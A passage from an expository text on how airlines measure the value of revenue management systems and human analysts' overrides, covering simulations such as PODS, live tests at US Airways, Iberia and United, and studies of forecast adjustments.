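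In *Simulation-Based Analysis of Forecast Performance Evaluations for Airline Revenue Management*, a dissertation written in cooperation with Lufthansa, Cleophas (2009) found the same circularity in tests of forecast accuracy. An airline can't compare forecast demand directly with bookings, because its booking limits held the bookings down. It can scale the bookings up, but the method for doing that is part of the forecast. It can also scale the forecast down using the limits, but those were calculated from the forecast.

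The no-control figure is also uncertain because it depends on the order in which customers arrive. On the example flight, 20 high-fare customers booked early enough to get a seat. If the airline instead assumes that all 90 discount customers came first, only ten high-fare customers get seats, revenue with no control falls to $17,500, and the score rises from 70 to 80 percent. Airlines that collect booking data only at intervals have to make such an assumption because they do not know the order of bookings between collections.

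Temath, Pölt and Suhl (2010), in *On the robustness of the network-based revenue opportunity model*, used simulation to test how much errors in estimated demand matter on a network. Researchers know the true demand in a simulation because they created it. Githiri describes the procedure, which researchers developed for Lufthansa. The researchers calculate the model's score from true demand and again from demand estimated from bookings, then check how closely the two scores agree as the estimates get worse. The model counts as robust if the agreement stays above a chosen minimum even at the largest error the airline expects.

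This early work assumed that demand for each fare was independent of demand for the others, which can overstate how well a system performs. In the spiral-down example, 60 people would have paid $400, but the airline sold only 23 seats at that fare and earned about $21,000. A calculation that assumes independent demand would include only 23 high-fare customers and put the best possible revenue at about $21,500. With no-control revenue of $16,000, the airline would appear to have captured about 91 percent of the possible gain. But it could have earned $24,000 by never offering the cheap fare, so it captured only 63 percent. Better unconstraining would not fix this, because the other 37 customers did buy tickets, but at a lower fare.

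Pölt, Suhl and colleagues (2013) confirmed that the traditional method does not give valid results when customers switch between fares or when the airline uses network control, and they extended it to cover customers who switch. Temath (2011), in *Performance measurement in airline revenue management*, tested such an extension with different rates of sell-up, the share of customers who pay more when a cheaper class closes. An airline has to estimate that rate before it can use the extended measure, as it does for fare adjustment.

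### Separating the analyst from the system

The basic method measures the combined performance of the software and the analysts. To separate their contributions, the airline also has to work out what the flight would have earned if analysts had not changed the system's recommendation. Mak suggested in 1992 that researchers could study analysts this way, using records of their daily work.

Suppose the system had recommended selling 70 discount tickets on the example flight, and an analyst cut the limit to 66. If the airline had sold all 70, it would have carried 30 passengers at $400 and earned $22,500, for a score of 50 percent. The analyst's cut accounts for the other 20 points of the flight's score. This calculation works only if the airline saved the original recommendation and the system did not later change the limit itself. It also misses the effect of any earlier forecast adjustment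 that influenced the recommendation.

Holm carried out this calculation for overbooking, on a sample of about 1,750 fully booked flights. Analysts had changed the recommended overbooking level on about 70 percent of them, and 64 percent of the changes were three seats or fewer on an average flight. Had the airline followed every recommendation, it would have earned 94.14 percent of the best possible revenue. The changes that helped added 0.54 percentage points and the ones that hurt subtracted 0.88, leaving the airline with 93.81 percent. The changes therefore lost the airline about $33 for every $10,000 it could have earned, not counting the analysts' pay.

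Holm concluded that the analysts spent too much time fine-tuning sensible recommendations and should intervene only when a recommendation looked unreasonable. The result is some of the most direct evidence from the period on what overrides were worth, but it covers only overbooking. Overbooking decisions are easier to judge than fare-class decisions because, after departure, the airline knows what share of its passengers turned up and can work out fairly well what would have happened with five more bookings.

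### Where the 2 to 5 percent comes from

Airlines and vendors often express the value of revenue management as a percentage gain in revenue. Belobaba and Wilson, in an undated article for *Airline Business*, wrote that people commonly quoted gains of 2 to 5 percent for an airline installing a basic system. They traced the range to simulations and real-world experiments that covered one airline at a time and did not account for its competitors.

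Few real-world experiments were available. Mak's 1992 review describes two live tests, one by Belobaba of automated limits at Western Airlines and one at Delta that measured sell-up. The range of reported gains probably comes more from simulation than from either test.

Other figures measure different things. Belobaba's 4 to 6 percent, for example, includes gains from overbooking. Githiri's thesis cites a gain of 4.5 percent at American in 1985, and gains of 2 to 12 percent from better systems on particular US routes. The 2 to 12 percent range comes from Weatherford and Pölt's simulations, but the thesis presents it as evidence about working airlines.

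The percentage gain from even a basic system varies with conditions. In Mak's simulation of a 150-seat plane, EMSR-b raised revenue by 0.7 percent over no control with three fare classes and by 7.7 percent with seven. In Belobaba and Wilson's simulations, an airline whose only rival had no system gained from 3.1 to 21.8 percent, depending on demand.

Large airlines have used some form of seat control for decades, so revenue gains measured against having no control are a poor guide to what one of them would earn by replacing its system in 2026. The gains also don't measure the value of analysts, because none of these figures comes from comparing a system with analysts' corrections to the same system without them.

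### Field experiments

An airline can avoid relying on a hypothetical baseline by changing how it manages some flights and leaving similar flights unchanged. Fuel prices, holidays and the economy then affect both groups, and if the airline assigns flights to the groups at random, other differences should mostly even out. BCG argued that airlines could find usable control groups despite day-to-day variation if they first worked out how large a change they needed to see and for how long.

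The Delta study that Mak reviewed is an early example. Catherine Bohutinsky, a researcher at MIT, picked flights where customers seemed likely to pay more and closed some of the cheaper classes early. The same flights ran under normal control in alternate weeks for comparison. She found that some customers moved up to a higher fare, mainly in the more expensive classes, but not on every flight.

In *Managing Airfares Under Competition*, Cohen, Jacquillat and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger experiment with an unnamed major airline on the fare ladder, the list of prices that a revenue management system moves up and down as seats sell. Airlines normally set the lowest fare and derive the rest from it by formula. They also tend to copy each other's lowest fare, even when one sells a direct flight and another a long connection. The researchers surveyed 9,000 markets and found that competitors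 matched ladders on 96.5 percent of itineraries.

The researchers suspected that matching fares made good itineraries too cheap at the start of the booking period. They randomly selected 22 markets, each a pair of cities, and raised the lowest fare on 4,913 high-quality itineraries there, which also raised the other fares on those itineraries. Another 13,842 itineraries in 121 markets kept their matched fares. The experiment affected 86,246 bookings, and the airline avoided special promotions while it ran.

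Revenue on the more expensive itineraries rose by 0.26 standard deviations and yield by 0.23, with no loss of sales or market share. A standard deviation measures how much results normally vary, so this is not a gain of 26 percent. If revenue typically varied by $10,000 from one itinerary to another, the gain would be $2,600. The airline sold fewer tickets early, when they were cheap, and more late. The benefit was greatest on competitive routes, long journeys, busy destinations and popular departure times, and it disappeared elsewhere.

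This is stronger evidence than a revenue opportunity score because the comparison group was real flights with real customers. However, itineraries in the same market share local events and competitors, so the number of markets (22) is a better measure of the experiment's size than the number of itineraries (4,913). The result also comes from one airline, whose rivals might respond differently if it stopped matching everywhere.

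Customers who switch flights can also distort tests of booking limits. A customer who finds the discount class closed on a test flight may buy a cheap ticket on one of the airline's comparison flights. If that flight has empty seats, the comparison group earns more and the test understates the benefit of the new limits. If it is nearly full, the customer may take a seat that someone else would have paid more for, and the test overstates the benefit. An airline can reduce the problem by assigning whole markets to each group, as Cohen and colleagues did, but this leaves fewer independent cases to compare.

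The same design can isolate the analysts, if an airline lets their overrides take effect on some flights and blocks them on others.

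## Simulations of competing airlines

No airline can run a field experiment on its rivals' revenue management systems, so researchers have mostly used simulation to study what happens when one airline adopts a method before its competitors, or when all of them adopt it. Much of this work comes from one program, the Passenger Origin-Destination Simulator (PODS).

### How PODS works

Boeing built the PODS simulator in the early 1990s from an older model that predicted which flights passengers would choose from a timetable. Wilson's MIT thesis, *The Value of Revenue Management Innovation in a Competitive Airline Industry* (1995), explains that the older model had no prices, so Boeing added fares and seat control. MIT joined the development in 1994, according to Belobaba's *ePODS Airline Management Educational Game* (2006), a lecture on a teaching version of the simulator.

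A consortium of airlines pays for much of the research. In November 2004, Belobaba listed its members as Continental, Lufthansa, SAS, Northwest, Delta, KLM and Air New Zealand, with a question mark beside Swiss. An undated page of the MIT Global Airline Industry Program gives the number of members as eight. The members use the findings to develop their own systems, so they have a reason to want realistic results.

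A run simulates the same set of flights many times in a row. For each departure, the program first decides how many people want to travel. It takes the average demand for each type of passenger in each market and multiplies it by a random factor:

factor = 1 + change in all markets + change in this market + change for this passenger type

If 60 leisure travelers want to fly on average, and the three changes are +15, +10 and −5 percent, the factor is 1.2 and the new average is 72. The program then adds further random variation.

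Next, the program divides the booking period into time frames. At the start of each one, every airline's system forecasts demand and resets its booking limits. The system uses only the airline's bookings on earlier simulated departures and has no access to the true averages or the passengers' preferences. If it closed a class early, it has to estimate unconstrained demand, as a real airline does.

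Passengers then arrive in random order. Each has a time window the trip must fit, a maximum fare, and a dollar value for the nuisance of each ticket restriction. The program rules out fares above the passenger's maximum and picks the remaining option with the lowest total cost (Belobaba 2006, *Pricing Challenges*).

Suppose a business traveler will pay up to $450 for a ticket and would pay $200 to avoid staying over a Saturday night. A $160 ticket that requires the stay effectively costs this traveler $360, so the traveler prefers an unrestricted ticket at $320. If one airline has closed its $320 class, the traveler may buy a $320 ticket from the other. If both airlines have only $400 tickets left, the traveler pays $400, and if they have only $500 tickets left, the traveler stays home.

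After each departure, the program adds the bookings to the airlines' histories and simulates the next departure. It leaves the first departures out of the final results because their forecasts still depend on starting values that the researchers supplied.

### Adopting seat control first or last

Wilson's simplest test had two identical airlines, each offering four fares on one daily flight, with both flights leaving at the same time. At first, both airlines sold seats first come, first served, though passengers still had to meet the conditions on cheap tickets. Wilson then had one airline use EMSR-a, and finally both. The table combines Wilson's results with those that Belobaba and Wilson published for other levels of demand.

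| Average demand as a share of seats | Revenue gain for the only airline with control | Revenue gain for each airline when both have it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1% | More than 3.1% |
| 90% | 8.2% | About 8.3% |
| 100% | 21.8% | 17.6% |
| 120% | 68.7% | About 43% |

The airline without control lost 1.4 percent of its revenue when demand was 90 percent of seats. Its rival turned away discount customers, a practice Belobaba and Wilson call "dumping", and these customers filled seats that the airline without control would have sold to late-booking business travelers.

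The rival's loss accounts for little of the first adopter's gain. For every $100,000 each airline had been earning, the first adopter gained $8,200 and its rival lost $1,400. At least $6,800 of the gain therefore came from passengers who found the cheap classes closed and paid more. When the rival adopted the same method, it recovered its loss and gained about as much as the first adopter, which kept its own gain.

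How much an airline benefits from being the first to restrict its cheap seats depends on how full the planes are. When demand is high, it can push many discount customers onto its rival's plane, but only until the rival restricts its cheap seats too. When planes are 80 percent full, a rival without restrictions has cheap seats to spare, so customers can avoid the first airline's higher fares. In that case, both airlines do better if both restrict their cheap seats.

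If an airline's rival already had seat control, adopting it late was still much better than never adopting it. At 120 percent, the airline gained 43 percent if it adopted seat control and lost 3 percent if it didn't.

But the airline with the better schedule can keep most of the benefit. In another test, a strong airline flew at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. and a weak one flew once a day, with demand again at 90 percent of seats.

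| Airlines with seat control | Weak airline flies at 1 p.m. | Weak airline flies at 5 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Strong only | Strong +9.3%, weak −2.2% | Strong +26.8%, weak −4.8% |
| Weak only | Strong −0.6%, weak +8.5% | Strong −0.9%, weak +8.9% |
| Both | Strong +7.6%, weak +7.4% | Strong +26.9%, weak +2.2% |

When both airlines flew at 5 p.m., the strong one had no competition in the morning peak. It could protect seats on its 9 a.m. flight and let the discount customers it refused look for space in the afternoon. The weak airline gained 8.9 percent by adopting first, but its gain fell to 2.2 percent once the strong one followed.

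Wilson also simulated a network of three cities with equal demand in each market. One airline flew nonstop from A to C, and its rival carried passengers through B on two local flights. When only the nonstop airline had control, its revenue rose by 3.4 percent, and the rival's revenue from passengers traveling from A to C rose by 14.3 percent. But those extra passengers took seats from local customers, so the rival's total revenue fell by 0.5 percent.

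### Network control against leg-based control

By 1995 most large US airlines had at least basic seat control, and researchers began to ask whether network control was worth adding. Lee's *Investigation of competitive impacts of origin-destination control using PODS* (1998) compared network control with EMSR-b on each leg, both for rivals that shared a hub city and for rivals with separate hubs.

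In later PODS experiments, network control earned 2.6 to 4 percent more than leg-based control when both used hybrid forecasting, which predicts separately how many customers want a particular fare class and how many will take whatever is cheapest. These gains are larger than Belobaba's general estimate of 1 to 2 percent. But hybrid forecasting by itself raised revenue under leg-based control by 1.7 to 2.6 percent, so an airline could get a good part of the benefit by improving its forecasts and keeping its old optimizer.

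### Continuous pricing and the response of rivals

More recent PODS studies have tested continuous pricing, in which an airline can offer any price within a range instead of choosing from a short list of filed fares. In *Continuous pricing algorithms for airline RM*, Szymański, Belobaba and Papen (2021) simulated two airlines and found gains of up to 2.0 percent for the first to adopt it and up to 1.2 percent when both did. In a doctoral thesis with a similar title, Szymański (2023) found gains of up to 3 percent that cost the rivals nothing, but the gains were highly sensitive to the airline's estimate of how customers respond to price.

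Long and Belobaba (2023), in *Airline revenue management with segmented continuous pricing*, found much larger effects when an airline also quoted different prices to business and leisure customers. They simulated four airlines and 572 markets, and assumed that the airline could identify a customer's type correctly 80 percent of the time. Within the limits of its lowest and highest filed fares, it quoted

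price = bid prices for the journey + L × (W − 1) ÷ ln 2

where L is the lowest fare and W is the airline's estimate of what the median customer of that type would pay, as a multiple of L. With a lowest fare of $200 and bid prices adding up to $150, a W of 1.2 for leisure customers gives a price of $208. A W of 2 for business customers gives $439.

The three rivals kept their ordinary fare classes. In the first test, they did not respond. In the second, they removed restrictions such as minimum stays but kept the advance-purchase deadlines. The totals in the last row are calculated from the figures for each airline.

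| Airline | Revenue before the change | Rivals do not respond | Rivals drop restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adopter | $3.06 million | +16.8% | −17.2% |
| Largest rival | $2.40 million | −3.3% | +0.8% |
| Low-cost rival | $1.00 million | −0.7% | +3.8% |
| Third rival | $1.72 million | −4.2% | +0.1% |
| All four | $8.18 million | +4.4% | −5.7% |

In the first test, the rivals lost about 30 percent as much as the first adopter gained, a larger share than in Wilson's test with two airlines. The first adopter won leisure customers by offering them cheap, unrestricted tickets close to departure. Once the rivals' tickets were unrestricted too, business travelers left the first adopter, and its revenue from them fell by almost half.

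Wilson concluded that competition in seat control was not a zero-sum game, because total revenue always rose. Long and Belobaba's second test was not zero-sum either, but the four airlines' combined revenue fell by almost 6 percent. Wilson's airlines could not have had such a loss, because they never changed their fares or ticket conditions in response to a rival.

The 16.8 percent gain also depended on a favorable choice of W. When the airline assumed a W of 3 for business customers throughout the booking period and 1.2 for leisure customers, its revenue rose by only 3.4 percent. It gained 16.8 percent when its estimates for business customers started lower and rose as departure approached. In the example above, a W of 3 would put the business price at $727, which would drive many customers away in the early weeks. The researchers chose these values instead of estimating them from bookings,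 and warned that their results could overstate the gain and the effect of the rivals' response.

### What forecast errors cost

Researchers can also use simulations to measure how much revenue an airline loses to forecast errors. *Simulation-based key performance indicators for evaluating the quality of airline demand forecasting* (Cleophas, Frank and Kliewer, 2009) proposes calculating this loss by comparing the revenue earned using each forecast with the revenue earned using a "psychic" forecast that is always right.

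Bierhuizen's master's thesis (2021) cites a 1990 finding by a different Lee that a 10 percent improvement in forecast accuracy can raise revenue on high-demand flights by 0.5 to 3 percent. Fiig, Weatherford and Wittman (2019) studied errors in price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales fall as the price rises. They found that a 10 percent bias can cost up to about 1 percent of revenue, and a 20 percent bias up to 4 percent.

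Doubling the error therefore roughly quadrupled the largest loss. Small errors also caused disproportionately small losses on the flight used to explain Littlewood's rule. If losses generally grow this way, Holm's advice on overbooking applies to forecasts too, and analysts should look for the few badly wrong forecasts and leave the nearly right ones alone.

A more accurate forecast doesn't always increase revenue. In *Revenue impacts of fare input and demand forecast accuracy in airline yield management*, Weatherford and Belobaba (2002) simulated flights using common seat-control methods with fare or demand inputs that differed from the true values. Accurate demand forecasts mattered most, but in some cases a wrong input raised revenue.

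A forecast error can raise revenue when it offsets a flaw in the optimizer. On the earlier flight with three fares, EMSR-b protected 71 seats for the two higher classes, when the optimum was 72. If the airline forecasts 31 customers at $250 instead of the correct 30, EMSR-b protects 72. The error gains the airline less than $7, but the gain can be much larger when the optimizer ignores customers who buy down, as in the spiral-down example.

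### Assumed passengers and missing analysts

The results of a simulation depend on how its passengers behave. Before adding competitors, Wilson tested a single flight with demand at 90 percent of seats. The flight earned an average of $4,181 with EMSR-a and $3,880 without control, a gain of about 8 percent. Wilson's figures for other assumptions imply a gain of only about 2 percent without advance-purchase rules, about 1 percent if all the passengers were leisure travelers, and 18 percent if they were all on business.

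Wilson also left out cancellations, no-shows and overbooking, and so considered the revenue gains an upper bound. Most of the competitive tests covered a single market. Long and Belobaba's network was far larger, but still had only four airlines and 44 cities.

The most important thing PODS omits for judging analysts is probably change over time. Demand in PODS varies at random around fixed averages, with no trends (Belobaba, *Introduction to PODS Passenger Choice Model*, 2006). A system can learn those averages from enough departures. Analysts are most useful when past bookings are a poor guide, for instance after a competitor enters a market or during a trade fair. The published PODS tests described here included no analysts and few situations in which an airline would have needed one.

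Rennie and colleagues came closer to simulating an override. They simulated flights with unusual demand and found that spotting it and promptly adjusting the forecast earned substantially more than ignoring it. This is evidence that good forecast adjustments are valuable, but not that analysts usually make them.

Adding simulated analysts to PODS would not settle the question, because the researchers would have to decide how often those analysts were right. In the earlier trade-fair examples, a forecast adjustment was worth making only if the analyst was right almost half the time. The true rate has to come from the records of real analysts.

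## Live tests at US Airways, Iberia and United

Few airlines have published a test of their analysts on real flights. In *The value of analyst interaction with revenue management systems*, Zeni (2003) described an experiment at US Airways that separated the analysts' effect from the system's. Zeni concluded that analysts added up to 3 percent to revenue.

Without such a test, analysts can easily be given too much credit. Bacon argued in *Man vs machine on the battlefield of airline revenue management* that a sophisticated system could not deliver its revenue gain of 5 percent or more without skilled analysts. On that reasoning, a group of 50 analysts at a large airline could be responsible for $1 billion to $2 billion a year, or $20 million to $40 million each. But this calculation credits the analysts with the whole gain, which would be just as impossible without the software. A 3 percent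 gain on the same revenue would be worth $12 million to $24 million per analyst.

The gain of "up to" 3 percent is a maximum, so the average may have been much lower. If analysts raised revenue by 3 percent on a tenth of an airline's flights and by nothing on the rest, the airline's total revenue would rise by only about 0.3 percent.

An average of 3 percent would be high for analysts correcting a system that mostly worked. On the two-fare flight used to explain Littlewood's rule, an analyst who knew about a trade fair could prevent a loss of 2.5 percent, but most flights are not affected by such an event. Analysts can add more revenue when the system itself is faulty. The flight in the spiral-down example earned $21,000 when it could have earned $24,000, so an analyst who recovered the difference on one in five such flights would raise average revenue by nearly 3 percent. Many systems still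 ignored customers who switch between classes when Zeni's study appeared in April 2003. Analysts would probably have less to correct in a system that accounts for these customers.

### Isolating the analysts

To measure the value of overrides, an airline has to pick the flights on which it will block them before its analysts see those flights. It cannot compare the flights analysts changed with the ones they left alone, because analysts look for flights selling unusually well or badly, and the two groups would differ even if every override were useless.

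Even then, the blocked flights still benefit from the analysts' earlier work. In the spiral-down example, suppose an analyst has always kept the $160 class closed, so the booking history correctly shows 60 customers at $400. On the first departure after the airline blocks overrides, the system forecasts from that history and earns $22,500, $1,500 less than the analyst would have earned. Its forecasts then deteriorate until the loss reaches $3,000 a flight. A short test would measure only the start of this decline and so understate the analyst's value.

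Other problems make analysts look better than they are. If the airline blocks overrides on half of an analyst's flights, the analyst has twice as much time for the other half. Analysts may also work harder because they know someone is measuring the results.

The airline must also decide how to handle emergencies during the test. If a storm cancels a flight, the airline can hardly forbid analysts to hold seats on the next one for stranded passengers. But if it allows emergency overrides in both groups, the test won't measure some of the most useful work that analysts do.

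Finally, the test has to include enough departures. Revenue on the two-fare flight averages about $23,750 per departure, with a standard deviation of about $3,200. The table shows how many departures the airline would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| True effect of analysts on revenue | Departures needed in each group |
|---|---|
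| 3% | About 320 |
| 1% | About 2,850 |
| 0.1% | About 285,000 |

These are minimum numbers, because they assume that demand on one flight is independent of demand on others. In practice, a good week for one flight is often a good week for many. To detect an effect of 0.1 percent, an airline with 2,000 legs a day would have to enroll every flight for more than nine months. At an airline with revenue of $20 billion and 50 analysts, 0.1 percent comes to $400,000 per analyst. Analysts could therefore easily pay for themselves with an effect too small for any practical test to detect.

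### Iberia's four methods

Iberia's test was meant to evaluate new software. Talluri, Castejon and colleagues (2009) had spent two years developing a program that modeled how different types of customers choose between available flights and fares, including competitors'. They doubted that a simulation would persuade Iberia's managers to use it, so they tried it on live flights, a step that *Proving the performance of a new revenue management system* calls a "calculated gamble". Three of the four researchers worked for the airline, and all four had an interest in the program's success.

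The test eventually covered ten markets, all served by point-to-point flights. Iberia had a monopoly in some and competed with traditional or low-cost airlines in others. The analysts chose the markets and probably favored ones that were performing poorly, since they would have been reluctant to experiment on routes that were doing well.

Four methods took turns controlling the test flights, each for a week from Monday to Sunday. One was Iberia's existing process, in which analysts corrected the software. The other three, the researchers' prototype and two systems from outside vendors, ran almost without human help. Every method used the same overbooking limits, so differences in overbooking could not affect the comparison. The researchers' biggest organizational problem was keeping analysts from interfering during the prototype's weeks.

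Switching methods on Mondays reduced the number of round trips split between two methods, because most business travelers came home within the week and most leisure travelers on restricted tickets stayed over Saturday night and returned on Sunday.

The test ran for nine months but covered four methods, so each got only about nine weeks. The researchers had hoped that differences between weeks would average out, but found nine weeks too few. They therefore compared each week with the same week a year earlier, and then with other Iberia flights in the same markets, which stayed under the existing process throughout.

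| | Existing process with analysts | Prototype | First vendor's system | Second vendor's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per seat, year before | €52.2 | €51.5 | €48.1 | €53.6 |
| Revenue per seat, during test | €60.7 | €59.4 | €56.9 | €59.4 |
| Change on test flights | +16.4% | +15.4% | +18.3% | +10.8% |
| Change on comparison flights | +14.2% | +9.4% | +16.5% | +9.6% |
| Difference in percentage points | 2.2 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

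Compared only with the previous year, the first vendor's system did best and the prototype came third. Once the researchers accounted for the comparison flights, the prototype was well ahead. It beat the existing process by 3.8 percentage points, which means about 3.5 percent more revenue per seat.

Talluri and colleagues gave no margin of error for these figures, but one result gives a rough idea of it. The test flights did 2.2 points better than the comparison flights even when the existing process controlled both. If that gap arose by chance, much of a 3.8-point lead could be due to chance too. The gap might also have arisen because analysts paid more attention to flights they knew were part of a test. The researchers expected such an effect and argued that it meant the prototype was being compared with the analysts at their best.

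The prototype's lead also depends on the results of the comparison flights, whose revenue grew by only 9.4 percent during the prototype's weeks. Some of their passengers may have moved to the test flights. If a test flight and its comparison flight are the same size, shifting 1.9 percent of one flight's revenue from the comparison flight to the test flight widens the difference by 3.8 points without any gain to Iberia. The prototype could cause this shift by offering lower fares, or by attracting business travelers and leaving the other flight with more leisure travelers. Customers could also have moved the other way, in which case the test understated the prototype's advantage. The researchers left the detailed statistical analysis of this problem to a companion paper.

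The main comparison excluded Easter because its date changes each year. This made the weeks easier to compare, but it also removed a holiday for which last year's bookings are a poor guide and analysts might have done better than the software.

The prototype used a different model of customers from Iberia's existing process and also had no analysts. Its lead, even if real, therefore does not show that the analysts were reducing revenue. If the old software would have earned €100 by itself and €103 with analysts, and the prototype earned €106.60, the prototype would have led by 3.5 percent even though the analysts had raised revenue by 3 percent. To separate the two effects, Iberia would also have had to run its old software without analysts, and ideally the prototype with them.

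The vendors' systems finished 0.4 and 1.0 points behind the existing process. Both differences were smaller than the gap between the two groups' flights under the existing process. On these routes, Iberia could apparently have replaced its software and its analysts' corrections with a commercial product with little change in revenue. The result might have been different with connecting traffic, which the test left out.

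Talluri and colleagues wrote that a good system should still accept analysts' input, because analysts will know things that no system will.

### United's forecasts

United tested one kind of override, the forecast adjustment. On October 18, 2016, Hunter Keay of the research firm Wolfe Research asked United's managers about errors in the airline's forecasts. Scott Kirby, United's new president, answered with an example from July. According to United Airlines' *Q3 FY2016 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2016), domestic bookings had been strong that month, and the airline tried raising its demand forecasts to match. It left its forecasts unchanged in one set of markets, raised forecast local demand by 100 percent in a second, and raised forecasts of both local and connecting demand by 20 percent in a third. The three sets ended up "0.2% different in outcomes".

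Kirby did not define "outcomes". Bacon, in *4 metrics for measuring airline revenue performance*, took the word to mean revenue, which is the most natural reading. Kirby also did not say how many markets the test covered, how long it ran or how United assigned markets to each set.

A 20 percent increase could easily have little effect on average. On the two-fare flight, a correct increase of that size gained less than 2 percent and a mistaken one lost about as much, so the gains and losses could nearly cancel out across many flights.

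Doubling a forecast should matter much more. If the system expects 80 high-fare customers instead of 40, it protects 83 seats and offers only 17 at the low fare. The flight then loses 21 percent of its expected revenue if high-fare demand still averages 40, but gains 27 percent if demand has doubled. These losses and gains would cancel out across a whole set of markets only by coincidence, so United's forecasts probably had little influence on the seats it sold.

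Bacon suggested two ways this could happen in a network system. One is that local fares are too low to compete for seats. In the earlier network example, 60 people want to fly from Denver to Chicago for $160, and the best plan seats 20 of them. If the forecast for that fare doubles to 120, the plan still seats only 20, and the bid price stays at $160. The other is that the flights feeding a hub are half empty. A connecting passenger then takes up a valuable seat on only one leg, so the connecting fare can beat local fares on that leg, however many local passengers the system forecasts.

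United's forecasts may also have been too small for doubling to make much difference, since almost all of them were for less than one passenger. Doubling a forecast of half a passenger in a high fare class, for example, raises it only to one. After a spiral-down, forecasts of high-fare demand may be so low that even a large percentage increase protects very few extra seats.

Analysts may have canceled the changes. Kirby said on the same call that United was "hand managing a lot of markets on the backend", after the system had made its recommendations. If the higher forecast closed a cheap class and an analyst thought the flight was selling too slowly, the analyst could reopen the class. If analysts did this, the test is weak evidence of what the forecasts would have done if United had left the system alone.

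An airline could tell these explanations apart by recording what happened between the forecast and the sale. Bacon recommended tracking which fare classes closed, whether the closures led to higher fares or empty seats, and how these patterns changed with the forecast. If the same classes stayed open after the forecast doubled, the system was not responding. If they closed and then reopened, someone was probably overruling it. Bacon wrote that most airlines adjusted their forecasts, as United had, but did not run such tests, so they did not know whether the adjustments raised revenue.

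Three years earlier, United Airlines (2013) had told investors that a biased demand forecast was one of the main reasons for disappointing revenue in the third quarter of that year. This is hard to reconcile with a system in which doubling a forecast makes almost no difference, unless the system or how analysts used it had changed in the meantime.

### Whether the three results conflict

The results from the three airlines seem to conflict, but they could all be right. Analysts appeared to raise revenue at US Airways, do worse than software at Iberia and waste their time on forecasts at United. Analysts can improve a poor system but do worse than a better one. They can also earn money by opening and closing fare classes at an airline where changing the forecasts has little effect.

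An airline that wants to keep its software and dismiss its analysts would learn most from an experiment like the one at US Airways. Iberia's test is more useful to an airline that is replacing its software and wants to know whether the new system can run unattended. United's result is a reason to check whether forecast adjustments actually change the booking limits. It is a weak guide to adjustments analysts make flight by flight, because United raised the forecasts for whole sets of markets by the same percentage.

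The published tests may also be skewed toward successes. Talluri and colleagues believed a number of airlines had run live tests without publishing them. An airline or a developer has more reason to publicize a method that worked than one that failed.

### Later tests

Live tests have continued, but the published ones mostly evaluate new algorithms or fares. The Sling reported that Delta executives told investors that tests of AI pricing had produced "amazingly favorable unit revenues", but the quoted phrase includes no number or comparison group.

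The Italian railway Trenitalia tested a new seat-control algorithm against its existing one in 2018. Berto, who worked on the system, reported in *Rail Yield Management. Trenitalia Case* (2019) that the company adopted the new algorithm after completing only 61 percent of the test because the early results were encouraging. This let Trenitalia expect the extra revenue sooner, but stopping a test when the results look good tends to exaggerate the gain, because chance may have inflated those results.

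The fare experiment by Cohen and colleagues is a better model for measuring analysts. The airline raised the lowest fares by 5 percent in 11 markets for four weeks while leaving another 11 alone, then swapped the two groups. The researchers also followed 88 similar markets and the same routes in the opposite direction. Revenue rose when the higher fares began and fell when they ended, so something else is unlikely to have caused the change. The airline's staff kept opening and closing fare classes as they had before, so the experiment did not test their work.

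An airline could test analysts this way by blocking overrides in half of its chosen markets and later swapping the halves. Four weeks would be too short, because many of the tickets for flights departing in that time would already have been sold with the analysts' help. The airline would need to block overrides from the day a flight went on sale, and wait several months before swapping so that the forecasts had time to adjust.

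## Records and laboratory studies of human forecast adjustments

Comparing the system's saved forecasts with the analysts' versions after departure is cheaper than a live test and covers many more decisions, but it measures accuracy rather than revenue.

### Airline forecasts before and after adjustment

Mukhopadhyay, Samaddar and Colville (2007) used booking and revenue data from a US airline to evaluate analysts' adjustments to passenger demand forecasts. According to *Decision biases in revenue management revisited* (Cleophas and Schüetze, 2022), the 2007 study found that analysts and algorithms together can outperform a fully automated system, as Zeni had concluded at US Airways. *Judgmental adjustments in revenue management* (Koupriouchina, 2019) lists this study and Zeni's among five airline studies from 1999 to 2016 that found human judgment valuable.

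Scoring an airline's forecasts against bookings is circular, as Cleophas described in 2009, because the forecasts influence the bookings. On the second departure in the spiral-down example, the system forecasts 42 customers at $400, although 60 people would pay that much if they had to. Suppose an analyst knows this and raises the forecast to 60. The airline then sells 42 tickets at $400, so the system's forecast looks perfect and the analyst's looks 18 too high. Without the adjustment, the airline would have sold only 32 tickets at that price and earned $700 less.

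Fiig, Weatherford and Wittman proposed a fairer score in *Can demand forecast accuracy be linked to airline revenue?* (2019). It compares actual bookings with the bookings the forecast implies, given the classes that were open when each customer booked. In the example, the cheap class sells out after about 31 percent of the customers have arrived. A forecast of 60 high-fare customers implies about 42 sales after that point, which matches the airline's records, so the analyst now gets the better score. A forecast of 42 implies only 29. The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions, the forecast with the smallest error of this kind also earns the most revenue.

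Forecasts of an airline's total revenue are easier to check, since the airline can observe the result directly. *Decomposing bias in expert forecasts* (Franses, 2010) studied monthly revenue forecasts that experts at KLM made between 2004 and 2008, one to three months ahead. The experts tended to forecast too high, especially in 2008, when revenue fell in every region, but they were still more accurate than Franses's statistical model. One month ahead, their typical error was 6.7, compared with 13.9 for the model, in units where monthly revenue ranged from about 240 to 440.

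The model was a weak benchmark, though. Franses fitted it to the experts' forecasts, using the season, the exchange rate, the oil price, and US industrial production and unemployment. It had no data on tickets already sold. KLM's experts also had forecasts from the airline's statistical models, but Franses did not have those forecasts for comparison. The experts evidently knew more than they could have learned from a few economic indicators, but they may not have improved on KLM's own models.

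### More than 12,000 adjustments at four companies

A much larger record comes from companies that forecast sales of individual products. For *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products from three manufacturers and a retailer. The manufacturers made medicines, food and household products. For each forecast, the researchers had the software's figure, the final figure and actual sales. Staff had adjusted 19 percent of the forecasts, usually after a meeting about promotions, prices, the weather and other influences on demand.

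The table shows errors as a percentage of actual sales. The researchers removed the most extreme values before calculating the means.

| Companies and direction of adjustment | Adjusted forecasts | Mean error, software | Mean error, adjusted | Median error, software | Median error, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
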